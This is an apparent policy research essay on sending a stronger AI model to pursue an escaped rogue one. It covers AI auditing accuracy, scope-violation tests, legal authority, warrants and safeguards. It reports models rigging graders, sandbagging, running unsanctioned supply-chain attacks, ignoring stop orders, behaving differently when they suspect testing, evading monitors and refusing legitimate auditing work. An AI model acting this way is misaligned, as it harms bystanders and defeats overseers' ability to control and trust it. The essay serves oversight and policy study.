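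Engels and colleagues set aside the case of a trusted Guard that is stronger than its opponent because, they say, nobody would then need their methods. Escalation assumes that a government has such a Guard, so their figures don't estimate whether a pursuing model would beat a rogue one. The figures are more relevant to whether people could supervise the pursuer, and on that question they support Vermeer. The authorities could send a trusted model if they had one stronger than the rogue model. But if they had to send a less trusted model because it was stronger, any increase in its lead over the rogue model would also increase its lead over the trusted models watching it.

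The games are simple, and the researchers instructed the models to deceive, which may differ from deception a model comes up with itself. Players in Wargames only described an escape. Later, *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no relation between the capability of nine language models and how much they missed as safety monitors, though so small a sample could reveal only a large effect. The same models were almost perfect once the instructions specified what to compare, so a government might improve its supervision more by writing better instructions than by buying a stronger monitor.

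Even a pursuer that usually wins may fail to remove every copy of a rogue model. Suppose it succeeds in 95% of its encounters with copies, and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of removing all of 100 copies is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A 99.9% success rate would raise that chance to about 90%, but with 10,000 copies it would again be close to zero. Unlike the fixed problems in a benchmark, a rogue model could learn from the encounters it survived, which would make these odds worse. The pursuer can learn too, but it has to find its opponent first.

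### When AI investigates AI

AI models have already done the kind of work an analytical pursuer would do, and the best example is the inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files from their message board. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that Wijk and colleagues repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the processing limit for their own AI agents, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The analysis used roughly $400,000 in API credits to run the models, or about $300 per transcript.

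People could not have read all this in the six days available. But Wijk and colleagues warned that their agents might have made errors that nobody caught, and that the agents' biases had probably influenced the researchers' own impressions. They also said that their method was not robust to analysis agents that tried to deceive them. Some of these problems are tolerable in an investigation into what happened last month, because other evidence may correct the errors. Responders wiping machines on an agent's advice would have less chance to notice a mistake.

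Andy Hall and Dan Thompson then tested how reliable such auditing is. They used METR's collection of transcripts from models working on software and research tasks, in which human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour. They asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find cases of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had changed the code that graded its work so that it always passed, and every auditor agreed with the human reviewers that this was cheating.

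When Hall and Thompson allowed the auditors to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Trying to catch more produced more false alarms. They concluded that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough for uses that require catching almost every case. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the work, much as commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face.

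In a search for a rogue model, almost every copy matters, and many of the computers searched are healthy. Suppose a pursuer checks 10 million computers, of which 10,000 hold a copy, with the accuracy the best auditors had in detecting sandbagging, catching 80% of copies and wrongly flagging 5% of healthy computers. It would find 8,000 copies, miss 2,000, and wrongly flag about 499,500 healthy computers. If it wiped every computer it flagged, it would wipe about 62 healthy ones for every infected one. Detecting a model's files may be far easier than judging a transcript, so the real error rate could be much lower. But a pursuer that cannot confirm its findings by some other means should not have permission to delete anything.

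AI developers need this kind of auditing whatever a government decides about pursuit. Bomey and Sabin report that researchers are investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI security incidents, of which only dozens had become public. No human team can read all of their records.

### Whether stronger models stay within bounds

A pursuer would mostly do things that are normally forbidden, under orders that permit them only against certain targets. The UK AI Security Institute has tested how well models respect such limits. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model faces a hard hacking challenge, has already failed at several approaches, and seems to have internet access by accident. The instructions listed the networks the model could attack, which did not include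 the public internet. Another model simulated the outside world, so nothing reached a real system. The institute also switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks.

The researchers counted how often a model left the permitted networks and attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project that its target used. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Many runs ended before the model had finished, so the rates could have been higher with more time.

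Clearer orders made Astra much less likely to attack outsiders. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Astra also asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of the runs in these scenarios, which the older models never did. It always received the same automated reply, telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it took this as permission. A government that wanted people to approve a pursuer's actions would therefore need a system that physically prevents an action until a person has agreed to it, because an instruction to ask first would not be enough.

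OpenAI's own tests point the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra respects limits considerably better than Sol does, and results from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, also favour Astra:

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted a supply-chain attack on outsiders | UK AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |
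| Attacked a decoy service outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a restriction after a warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on an agents' message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI's interest in favourable results is not enough to explain the difference. The tests put the models in different situations, and a model can be careful in one and reckless in another. The decoy test placed a tempting target inside the test environment, while the institute's scenarios required the model to think of attacking somebody outside it. Results also vary between versions of the same test. In an earlier round, described in the system card, the institute saw this kind of attack from Astra in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly addressed internet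 access.

Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected a test. Souly and colleagues think this could explain some of the attacks, since a model that believes its victims are imaginary has less reason to avoid harming them. The same suspicion could equally explain good behaviour. Apollo found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in about half its samples at the highest reasoning effort, and said that Astra's low rates of misconduct were therefore not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI adds that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than Sol's did, and that models like Astra could evade the company's monitors if they tried to. A pursuer that broke its limits might therefore be harder to catch than an older model.

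Real events suggest that a model's belief that its victims are imaginary offers little reassurance, because the victims may be real. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of the runs a model acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on a real software developer, whom it described in its reasoning as simulated.

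Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later recreated this attack in simulation. They stopped Mythos 5's record just before it submitted the malicious code, edited the model's summary of its earlier work, and let it continue. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually said, when the researchers asked it directly, that doing so would harm a real person. When they then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

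This is perhaps the most worrying result for a pursuer, because responders have to be able to call it off mid-operation. However, the order not to attack was in the model's own notes, and the model might be more likely to obey an order from its operator. Operators who controlled the pursuer's computers could also switch it off, but that would not stop any copies it had left on other people's machines. This is a good reason to require it to work from the government's data centres and never install itself elsewhere.

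It is unclear whether models go further out of bounds as they become more capable. The rates rose from 0% to 6.3% to 29.2% across three successive OpenAI models, and a more capable model can at least complete attacks that a weaker one would abandon. But each model also had different training, so the test cannot separate the effect of capability from that of other changes. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack in the institute's scenarios, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often continued one that was already under way. In the same experiment, Opus 5.5 never attacked, although it came out later than the other Anthropic models tested. The researchers think that it may partly have realised that they were testing its behaviour, but its result is still evidence against any simple rule that stronger models are worse.

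In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next model after GPT-6 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision with the risk that existing safeguards will not be enough for future models. The decision shows that a developer may not trust the stronger model it has built. In an emergency, a government that needed a model to contain a dangerous one might have only a model like this available. Without published results from those tests, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether greater capability caused the problem.

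### Flaws that pursuer and target share

Few companies can build a model strong enough to pursue a rogue one, so both models may well come from the same developer. This would help in some ways, because the developer knows how the rogue model probably learned its habits and may have a copy to study. But similar training may also have taught both models the same bad habits, and the pursuer may share weaknesses that the rogue model finds in itself.

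In a mild example from the July investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they used to read transcripts, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not tell from this whether a model from another company would have been more sceptical. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models favour others from the same developer.

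A pursuer could also fall under its target's influence. Most of the agents that had spent a few hours on the July message board joined the attack once it began, and a pursuer searching infected machines would continually read messages from rogue agents. In OpenAI's test with a simulated message board, Astra engaged with the board in 27% of samples and followed none of its improper instructions, which is encouraging. But a test designer wrote those messages, rather than a capable model that had studied Astra.

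One precaution is to have another company's model check the pursuer, but this helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, and 10% when they miss exactly the same actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI often continued an attack that they said would do harm, so buying from two suppliers does not guarantee independent errors. Bengio's plan for several defensive laboratories has the same limitation if they all train their models in similar ways.

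### When the risk would be worth taking

A government that had a pursuer ready would still need a rule for deciding whether to use it. Let q be the chance of containing the rogue model without the pursuer and s the chance with it. Let L be the harm if containment fails, r the chance that people lose control of the pursuer, and M the further harm in that case. The expected harm is (1 − q)L without the pursuer and (1 − s)L + rM with it. Deploying the pursuer reduces expected harm only if

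(s − q)L > rM.

Suppose the pursuer raises the chance of containment from 50% to 70%, and a failure would cost $100 billion. Losing the pursuer would cost $1 trillion, because it is more capable than the model it chases. The left side is then $20 billion, so r has to be below 2%. If ordinary responders already had a 65% chance of containing the model, the limit would fall to 0.5%. The rule should also count any damage the pursuer does while working as intended. If it broke $5 billion worth of other people's systems, as a far more destructive version of Welchia might, the limit in the original example would be 1.5%.

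The rule also makes Vermeer's dilemma more precise, because a government would choose both whether to send the pursuer and how much freedom to give it. Suppose a tightly restricted version achieves containment 60% of the time and has a 0.1% chance of escaping control. With the other figures unchanged, it reduces expected harm by $10 billion through containment and adds $1 billion through the risk of escape, for a net gain of $9 billion. A freer version with a 70% chance of containment and a 1.5% chance of escape reduces expected harm by $20 billion but adds $15 billion. Its net gain is only $5 billion, so it would be the worse choice even though it is more likely to win.

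A limit of 2% applies to only one deployment. Engels and colleagues point out that if each deployment carries the same risk of permanently losing control, the chance of avoiding that loss shrinks exponentially with the number of deployments. At 2% each time, it would fall to about half after 34 deployments. This matters if Krueger is right that each emergency would be used to argue for sending another pursuer.

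Nobody can yet estimate these inputs well. The institute's two results for Astra under explicit limits were 4 out of 49 (about 8%) and 2 out of 500 (0.4%), one above the limit and one below it. Neither is an estimate of r, because a model that attacks the wrong target once has not necessarily escaped control for good, and the first figure comes from scenarios chosen because they caused trouble. But the gap between the results gives some idea of how uncertain an estimate of r would be.

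To be 95% confident that r is below 2%, testers would need about 150 realistic trials without a single loss of control, which is feasible. But a pursuer would probably consist of many agents. If it had 1,000 and each could escape independently, each agent's risk would have to be below about 0.002%, and showing that would take roughly 150,000 trials without a loss of control. Copies of one model probably tend to fail together, in which case fewer trials would be enough, but a single unexpected situation could then cause many of them to escape at once.

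The quantity s − q would be easier to study. Testers could release a stand-in for a rogue model on a large isolated network and have experienced responders try to contain it, with a pursuer in half the trials and without one in the rest. Between trials, a separate team should improve the stand-in using lessons from earlier trials, since beating only a fixed opponent would not show much. The same exercise could test whether the pursuer obeys an order to stop halfway through, stays off machines whose owners are off limits, and rejects advice from its target. Running it with pursuers and monitors from several developers would show how often they fail in the same way.

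These tests would need far better isolation than the ones from which models escaped in 2026. Testers would also need to choose difficult attacks when checking the monitors, because one component of such an evaluation can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable, according to a November case study from the UK AI Security Institute. If the pursuer could tell that it was in an exercise, its good behaviour would be little evidence of how it would behave in an emergency.

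No exercise could measure M, the harm from losing a model more capable than any that has yet escaped. A government would have to rely on expert judgement, and large changes in that judgement would be the main problem. If M were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the acceptable risk in the original example would be only 0.2%.

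## Who would decide, and under what law

Even after measuring the risks of a pursuing model, a government would need someone with the legal authority to send it. In the United States, no federal statute specifies who may declare a loss-of-control event. Officials would have to rely on laws Congress wrote to address hacking, exports and national emergencies. President Trump created several AI bodies in autumn 2026, but so far they mostly coordinate and advise.

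### Declaring an incident

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency to study how senior officials might handle such a decision. It ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president on security policy, and had to recommend a response.

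In the first turn, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they did not communicate or reveal any motive.

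The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue model was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruled out the appropriate response a week later.

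The players would have strengthened the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolated suspect data centres, and planned how to neutralise dangerous robots. These steps made sense whoever was responsible, so an official could reasonably take them on weak evidence. Sending a model to pursue the dangerous one should require much better evidence, because it would be useless against terrorists and might start a war if it entered Chinese computers by mistake.

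In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players suggested writing rules of engagement for such an opponent before a crisis. RAND told the players who was responsible, which made attribution much easier than it would be in reality, where a government might still be arguing about it after a week.

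A series of outages in November 2026 showed how easily officials can confuse the matter. Microsoft services failed on 12 November. The next day, a communications failure led the Federal Aviation Administration to halt takeoffs nationwide for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had problems on 16 November. That day the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert suspected "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), the expert theorized that programs able to rewrite their own code were setting off changes that overwhelmed older systems.

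Mullin said he was 98% certain that the outages were not a cyberattack, but he gave no technical evidence for the AI theory. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that the aviation investigation focused on a contractor's installation of a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The installation led to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and overloaded a government network, though investigators did not yet know exactly why. That Wednesday, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes", according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*.

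Mullin was speaking on television, not exercising a legal power. But under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary would decide whether an AI incident had occurred. The bill's threshold of $100 million in damage would have been easy to meet, since the grounding alone would have reached it at a loss of less than $6,000 per cancelled flight. The decision would therefore have depended almost entirely on the cause. The bill would have required Mullin to consult Clayton, who disagreed with the theory, but not to follow his advice.

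If rogue models rarely cause major outages, officials have good reason to demand technical evidence before blaming one. Suppose a rogue model causes one in 1,000 major outages, and several systems fail within days of each other in 90% of those cases but only 5% of ordinary ones. When officials see such a cluster, the chance that a rogue model is responsible is still under 2% (0.0009 ÷ 0.05085). Copies of a model's files on the affected machines, or records of its commands, would be much stronger evidence than the timing.

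The government may soon have better evidence. Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chair, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120-day deadline would fall on about 12 February 2027. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

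The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is to consider how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its instructions therefore concern coordination and do not clearly let it declare an incident. It is also unclear who would meet to advise the president. RAND gave that job to the National Security Council, but Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that Trump's June order on advanced AI gives the council no role.

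### Approving models and choosing customers

Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the government's voluntary review covers. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, now also leads domestic policy discussions about AI. These officials understand hacking and can see the classified evidence. But their agencies also break into foreign computers, so they would benefit from the models they kept from everyone else. A civilian agency without that interest would be a better judge, if it could hire enough experts.

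The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, has a more fundamental objection to restrictions on AI. It holds that the First Amendment protects people who use AI to create and share information, just as it protects people who use a printing press or a camera. Greg Lukianoff, who heads the group, told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that the most chilling threat from government was overregulation that would limit what people could learn with AI.

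On this view, approved-only access resembles a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. American courts presume such rules are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and prove that the law did not protect it. An AI regulator held to the same standard could not delay its decision indefinitely or make a developer prove that its model was harmless.

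The courts have not settled how far this protection extends to software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician whom export rules had stopped from publishing the source code of an encryption program. The panel considered the code a form of expression, but the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Model weights are a harder case because, unlike source code, they are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Users seem to have a stronger argument than developers, since they ask a general-purpose model about politics, medicine and history. Banning the whole model would restrict all of that to prevent a few kinds of harm.

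The government can reply that it wants to restrict dangerous abilities, not ideas. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and the Court gave considerable weight to the government's security concerns. This is a substantial reply, but Congress had debated and passed the TikTok law. The restrictions of June 2026 were not based on a comparable statute, and the Commerce Department gave Anthropic almost no written explanation for them.

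Secrecy makes both the free-speech objection and the security reply hard to assess. If the government published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to pass it, and attackers might learn which skills worried officials most. These risks justify keeping the questions secret, but not the pass mark, the deadlines or the reasons for a refusal. If those are secret too, developers cannot challenge the standard and the public cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly.

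Officials who choose a model's customers can also favour their friends. If one bank gets the best model for finding flaws and its competitor does not, the first bank gains a commercial advantage as well as better security. Even honest officials would tend to choose large companies they already know. Companies hoping to be chosen would have a reason to avoid criticising the administration, and FIRE's concerns would then extend to speech unrelated to AI. Published criteria would reduce these risks. For example, an agency could accept any hospital or power company that verified its identity and met a security standard.

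A developer that is refused approval should be able to appeal to someone outside the agency. Export controls are a poor model for this, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions from the law courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that is harder than arguing that an official misread the evidence.

### Entering other people's computers

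American police have already deleted malicious software from other people's computers with a judge's permission. The clearest legal basis is Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which since December 2016 has let one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers when they are spread across five or more federal districts. Before that, investigators generally needed a warrant in each district where they wanted to search a computer.

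Court documents and Justice Department announcements describe three operations that came close to a pursuit:

| Operation | Warrants | Scope | Notice to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange servers, April 2021 | A federal court in Houston | Copied and deleted web shells on hundreds of American servers | Email from the FBI, sent through internet providers where it had no address |
| KV botnet, December 2023, announced January 2024 | A federal court in Houston | Deleted malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked contact with the botnet | From the FBI or through internet providers |
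| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | Nine from a federal court in Pennsylvania | Deleted malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks | Through internet providers |

Before the FBI's 2021 operation, hackers had broken into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners had removed the shells, but hundreds remained. The FBI entered through the shells left by one hacking group, copied them as evidence and sent each server a command to delete its shell. It identified every shell by its exact location on the server. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware, so owners still had to do both.

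Chinese state hackers were using the KV botnet, which consisted mostly of old Cisco and Netgear routers in homes and small offices, to hide attacks on critical infrastructure. The FBI tested its commands on the same types of router, then used them to remove the malware and add temporary settings to stop the botnet from reconnecting. Owners could undo those settings by restarting the router, but it would then be vulnerable again.

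PlugX was spying software. The Justice Department said the Chinese government had paid the hackers who used it. The French security company Sekoia found a way to send the malware a command that made it delete itself. The FBI tested the command and confirmed that it did not affect the computers' normal functions. The warrants expired on 3 January 2025, and the government announced the operation 11 days later.

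These cases show that a government can lawfully change software on thousands of machines without asking their owners, contrary to a common objection to pursuit. The American government has done so repeatedly, apparently with little disruption. But each warrant covered a known program and a few commands that the FBI had tested, so the judge could read what the FBI would send and ask what it might break.

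An adaptive pursuing model would choose its commands as it ran. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe particularly the place to be searched and the things to be seized. A warrant worded only as "remove the rogue model by any effective means" would leave almost every important decision to software. The pursuing model might also have to break in through a new flaw, whereas in the Exchange and PlugX operations the FBI used access that the malware already provided.

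A judge could approve a list of permitted actions in advance. The list might allow the pursuing model to read the names of running programs, copy files that matched the rogue model and stop those files from running, but not to open personal documents or install anything permanent. The model would need the judge's approval for anything else. These limits would make it less adaptable, which is the problem Vermeer identified, but a court could use the list to determine what counted as a violation.

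Rule 41 may also fail to cover a true loss-of-control event. Its botnet provision applies when the government is investigating a particular computer crime. Only a person or an organisation can commit that crime, and it is possible that nobody intended to break into anything. Prosecutors might find someone who had used the rogue model deliberately, but if they did not, a judge could fairly refuse a warrant. Congress could close this gap by letting judges authorise the removal of a program that is spreading without permission, even if nobody has committed a crime.

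The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in October 2026 to coordinate its cases. It includes the FBI and the National Security Division, so a request to pursue a rogue model would probably involve it. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its founding memo concerns foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. The memo therefore addresses misuse. Prosecutors can be asked to notify the task force when they open an AI case, but ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that they can skip this if public safety is in imminent danger.

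### Machines in other countries

An American judge's warrant generally has no force abroad. The nine PlugX warrants covered only computers in the United States, while French police and Sekoia led the international operation. That arrangement worked partly because the command was simple and the countries involved trusted one another. It would be much harder to persuade another government to let in an American model that chooses its own methods.

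The government may not know which country a computer is in. In 2015 the FBI obtained a warrant in Virginia to identify visitors to a hidden website that distributed images of child abuse. The visitors had concealed their locations, and the FBI ended up searching more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Those searches mainly collected identifying information, and deleting files from a foreign hospital's computer would be far more intrusive.

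A president could instead ask the military to act abroad. American law lets the Defense Department carry out authorised operations in cyberspace to defend the country, including in response to an attack by a foreign power. A rogue model is not a foreign power, but the wording probably does not limit the military to such attacks. If the president wanted to hide the American role, the law on covert action would normally require a written finding and notice to Congress's intelligence committees. Neither route requires a judge's approval, so a model pursuing the rogue one abroad could face the least outside review, even though it would be most likely to cause an international crisis there.

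After a summit in September 2026, the White House said that the United States and China would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Players in all four runs of RAND's exercise had wanted something like it. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the wider talks would also cover how to test advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control.

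The two countries would still have to decide when to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a warning. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

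Triolo's test would also call for a warning about an American model that entered a Chinese computer in pursuit of a rogue one, so the United States should tell China before sending it and say how to recognise it. The warning would help Chinese responders distinguish the pursuer from the rogue model. It might also help Chinese intelligence study an American cyberweapon, and the rogue model might read it if it had infected Chinese government machines. These risks might well lead an American president to say nothing. An agreement made before a crisis could make silence less tempting by specifying what each side must reveal, such as the time and purpose of an operation but not the security flaws it exploits.

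A channel with China would also leave out many countries with a stake. VOA notes that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. If a rogue model reached machines in 50 countries, negotiating separately with each would take too long. A better arrangement would let each country decide in advance whether it wanted help, a warning or no foreign model on its networks.

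### Who holds the pursuing model

The developer of a rogue model would have a severe conflict of interest in supplying the model used to contain it, though the developer might be the obvious supplier. It would want responders to find that the incident was small and that its other models were safe. It might delete copies that outside investigators needed as evidence, and it could be paid to clean up a problem it had caused. These problems could arise even if the company acted in good faith. For example, a company that believed in its methods could be too quick to trust a second model made with them.

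A government could limit the developer's conflict of interest while still drawing on its knowledge. The developer would have to hand over its records and a copy of the rogue model. Another company would supply the model used to pursue it, and an independent team would keep the evidence. The developer could advise but would not decide when the search was finished. This arrangement would be difficult if only one company had a strong enough model.

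The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 offers only partial protection. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised board oversight and audits. At the meeting on 3 December, they said they aimed to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. But each company hires its own auditor, and its directors have a duty to its shareholders. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A binding version should let someone other than the company choose the evaluators who judge whether a model is safe to send after a dangerous one.

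Giving the model to the government would remove the company's conflict of interest but concentrate power. A government with a model that could enter millions of infected machines could probably also use it to enter the machines of journalists, opposition parties and foreign companies. If approved-only access were also in force, hardly anyone outside the government would have a comparable model to detect such intrusions. Bengio's concern about power in a few hands therefore applies especially to a programme that combined both measures.

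Splitting control would help. A government could use a technique called secret sharing to encrypt the model's weights so that nobody could use them without, say, three of five keys. The keys could go to the agency in charge, the developer, a court, an independent evaluator and an official answerable to Congress. Suppose each keyholder can be reached within an hour 90% of the time, independently of the others. At least three would be reachable about 99% of the time, but all five only 59% of the time. If each independently had a 5% chance of agreeing to an abusive request, the chance that at least three would agree would be about 0.1%. Keyholders are likely to give in to the same political pressure, so the real protection would be weaker. The keys would protect only the stored weights. Once the model was running, its operators could misuse it unless the keyholders could also stop it.

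The American government might not have to pay for damage that a pursuing model caused. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgement and claims that arise abroad. A hospital whose records the model erased might therefore get nothing. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but there are exceptions for emergencies. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies whose facilities in Manila the US Army had destroyed so that advancing Japanese forces could not use them.

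The company that supplied the pursuing model might also escape liability. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier can avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. But it is hard to see how anyone could write precise specifications for a model that invents its own methods, so companies would probably demand immunity from Congress before lending one.

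Congress should set up a compensation fund before it considers immunity. Developers of the most capable models could pay into it, with an extra charge for a company whose model had escaped. Owners of damaged systems could then claim compensation without proving negligence. This would be fairer to them, and the expected claims would give the government a reason to count that damage when it decided whether to send a stronger model to contain an escaped one.

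### Stopping the model and ending the powers

In the PlugX operation, each warrant expired after a limited period, and the FBI had to return to court for another. A pursuing model's permissions could work the same way, with its network access ending automatically when the warrant expired. An official who wanted to continue would have to explain what the model had removed, what it had broken and why ordinary responders could not finish the work.

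Powers to pursue a rogue model should end on a fixed date. If they lasted "until the threat is over", they might never end, since nobody could prove that the last copy was gone. Even annual expiry may not be enough, because under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 a president can renew an emergency without a vote in Congress. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. The powers to pursue a rogue model should expire within weeks unless a court extends them, and within a few months unless Congress votes to continue them.

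The main safeguards check different things and cost different amounts of time:

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Likely delay in a crisis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial approval | Weak evidence and unlimited searches | Hours | Judges depend on the government's technical claims |
| Independent evaluators | A developer overrating its own model | Little, if they finish before the crisis | Few outsiders have the skills |
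| Expiry dates | Emergency powers that become permanent | None at first | Officials may renew them out of habit |
| Appeals | Unfair refusals and mistaken targets | None, if the order stays in force meanwhile | They cannot restore deleted data |
| Notice to other states | A state mistaking the pursuit for an attack | Minutes to hours | The notice may reveal secrets |

Judicial approval seems the most valuable of these for pursuit, because it comes from someone outside the chain of command before any damage is done. Officials would also be most tempted to skip it. During a six-hour hearing, the number of machines a rogue model had infected would grow by about 41% if it doubled every 12 hours, but only about 6% if it doubled every three days. The case for skipping a judge depends on how fast the model is spreading, which responders would have to measure.

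A court could do much of the review before an emergency by examining a general plan, including the permitted actions, the tests the pursuing model had passed and the machines it must never touch. During an incident, a judge would then only have to decide whether the evidence matched the plan. Federal judges can already issue warrants by telephone, so the decision might take less than an hour.

American surveillance law offers a way to handle cases that cannot wait even that long. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence. But a court cannot restore a deleted file or undo an attack on another country's network, so the same procedure would be too permissive for a pursuing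 model.

A safer rule would allow action without a judge only when the owner could reverse it. Officials could immediately suspend a cloud account or block a machine's contact with known infected ones, much as the FBI's temporary settings did on the KV botnet's routers. They would need a warrant to delete files, install software or enter a system that people's lives depend on. Waiving the warrant for medical equipment or power plants would be dangerous even in a fast outbreak, because the pursuing model could kill people before a judge had heard about the operation.
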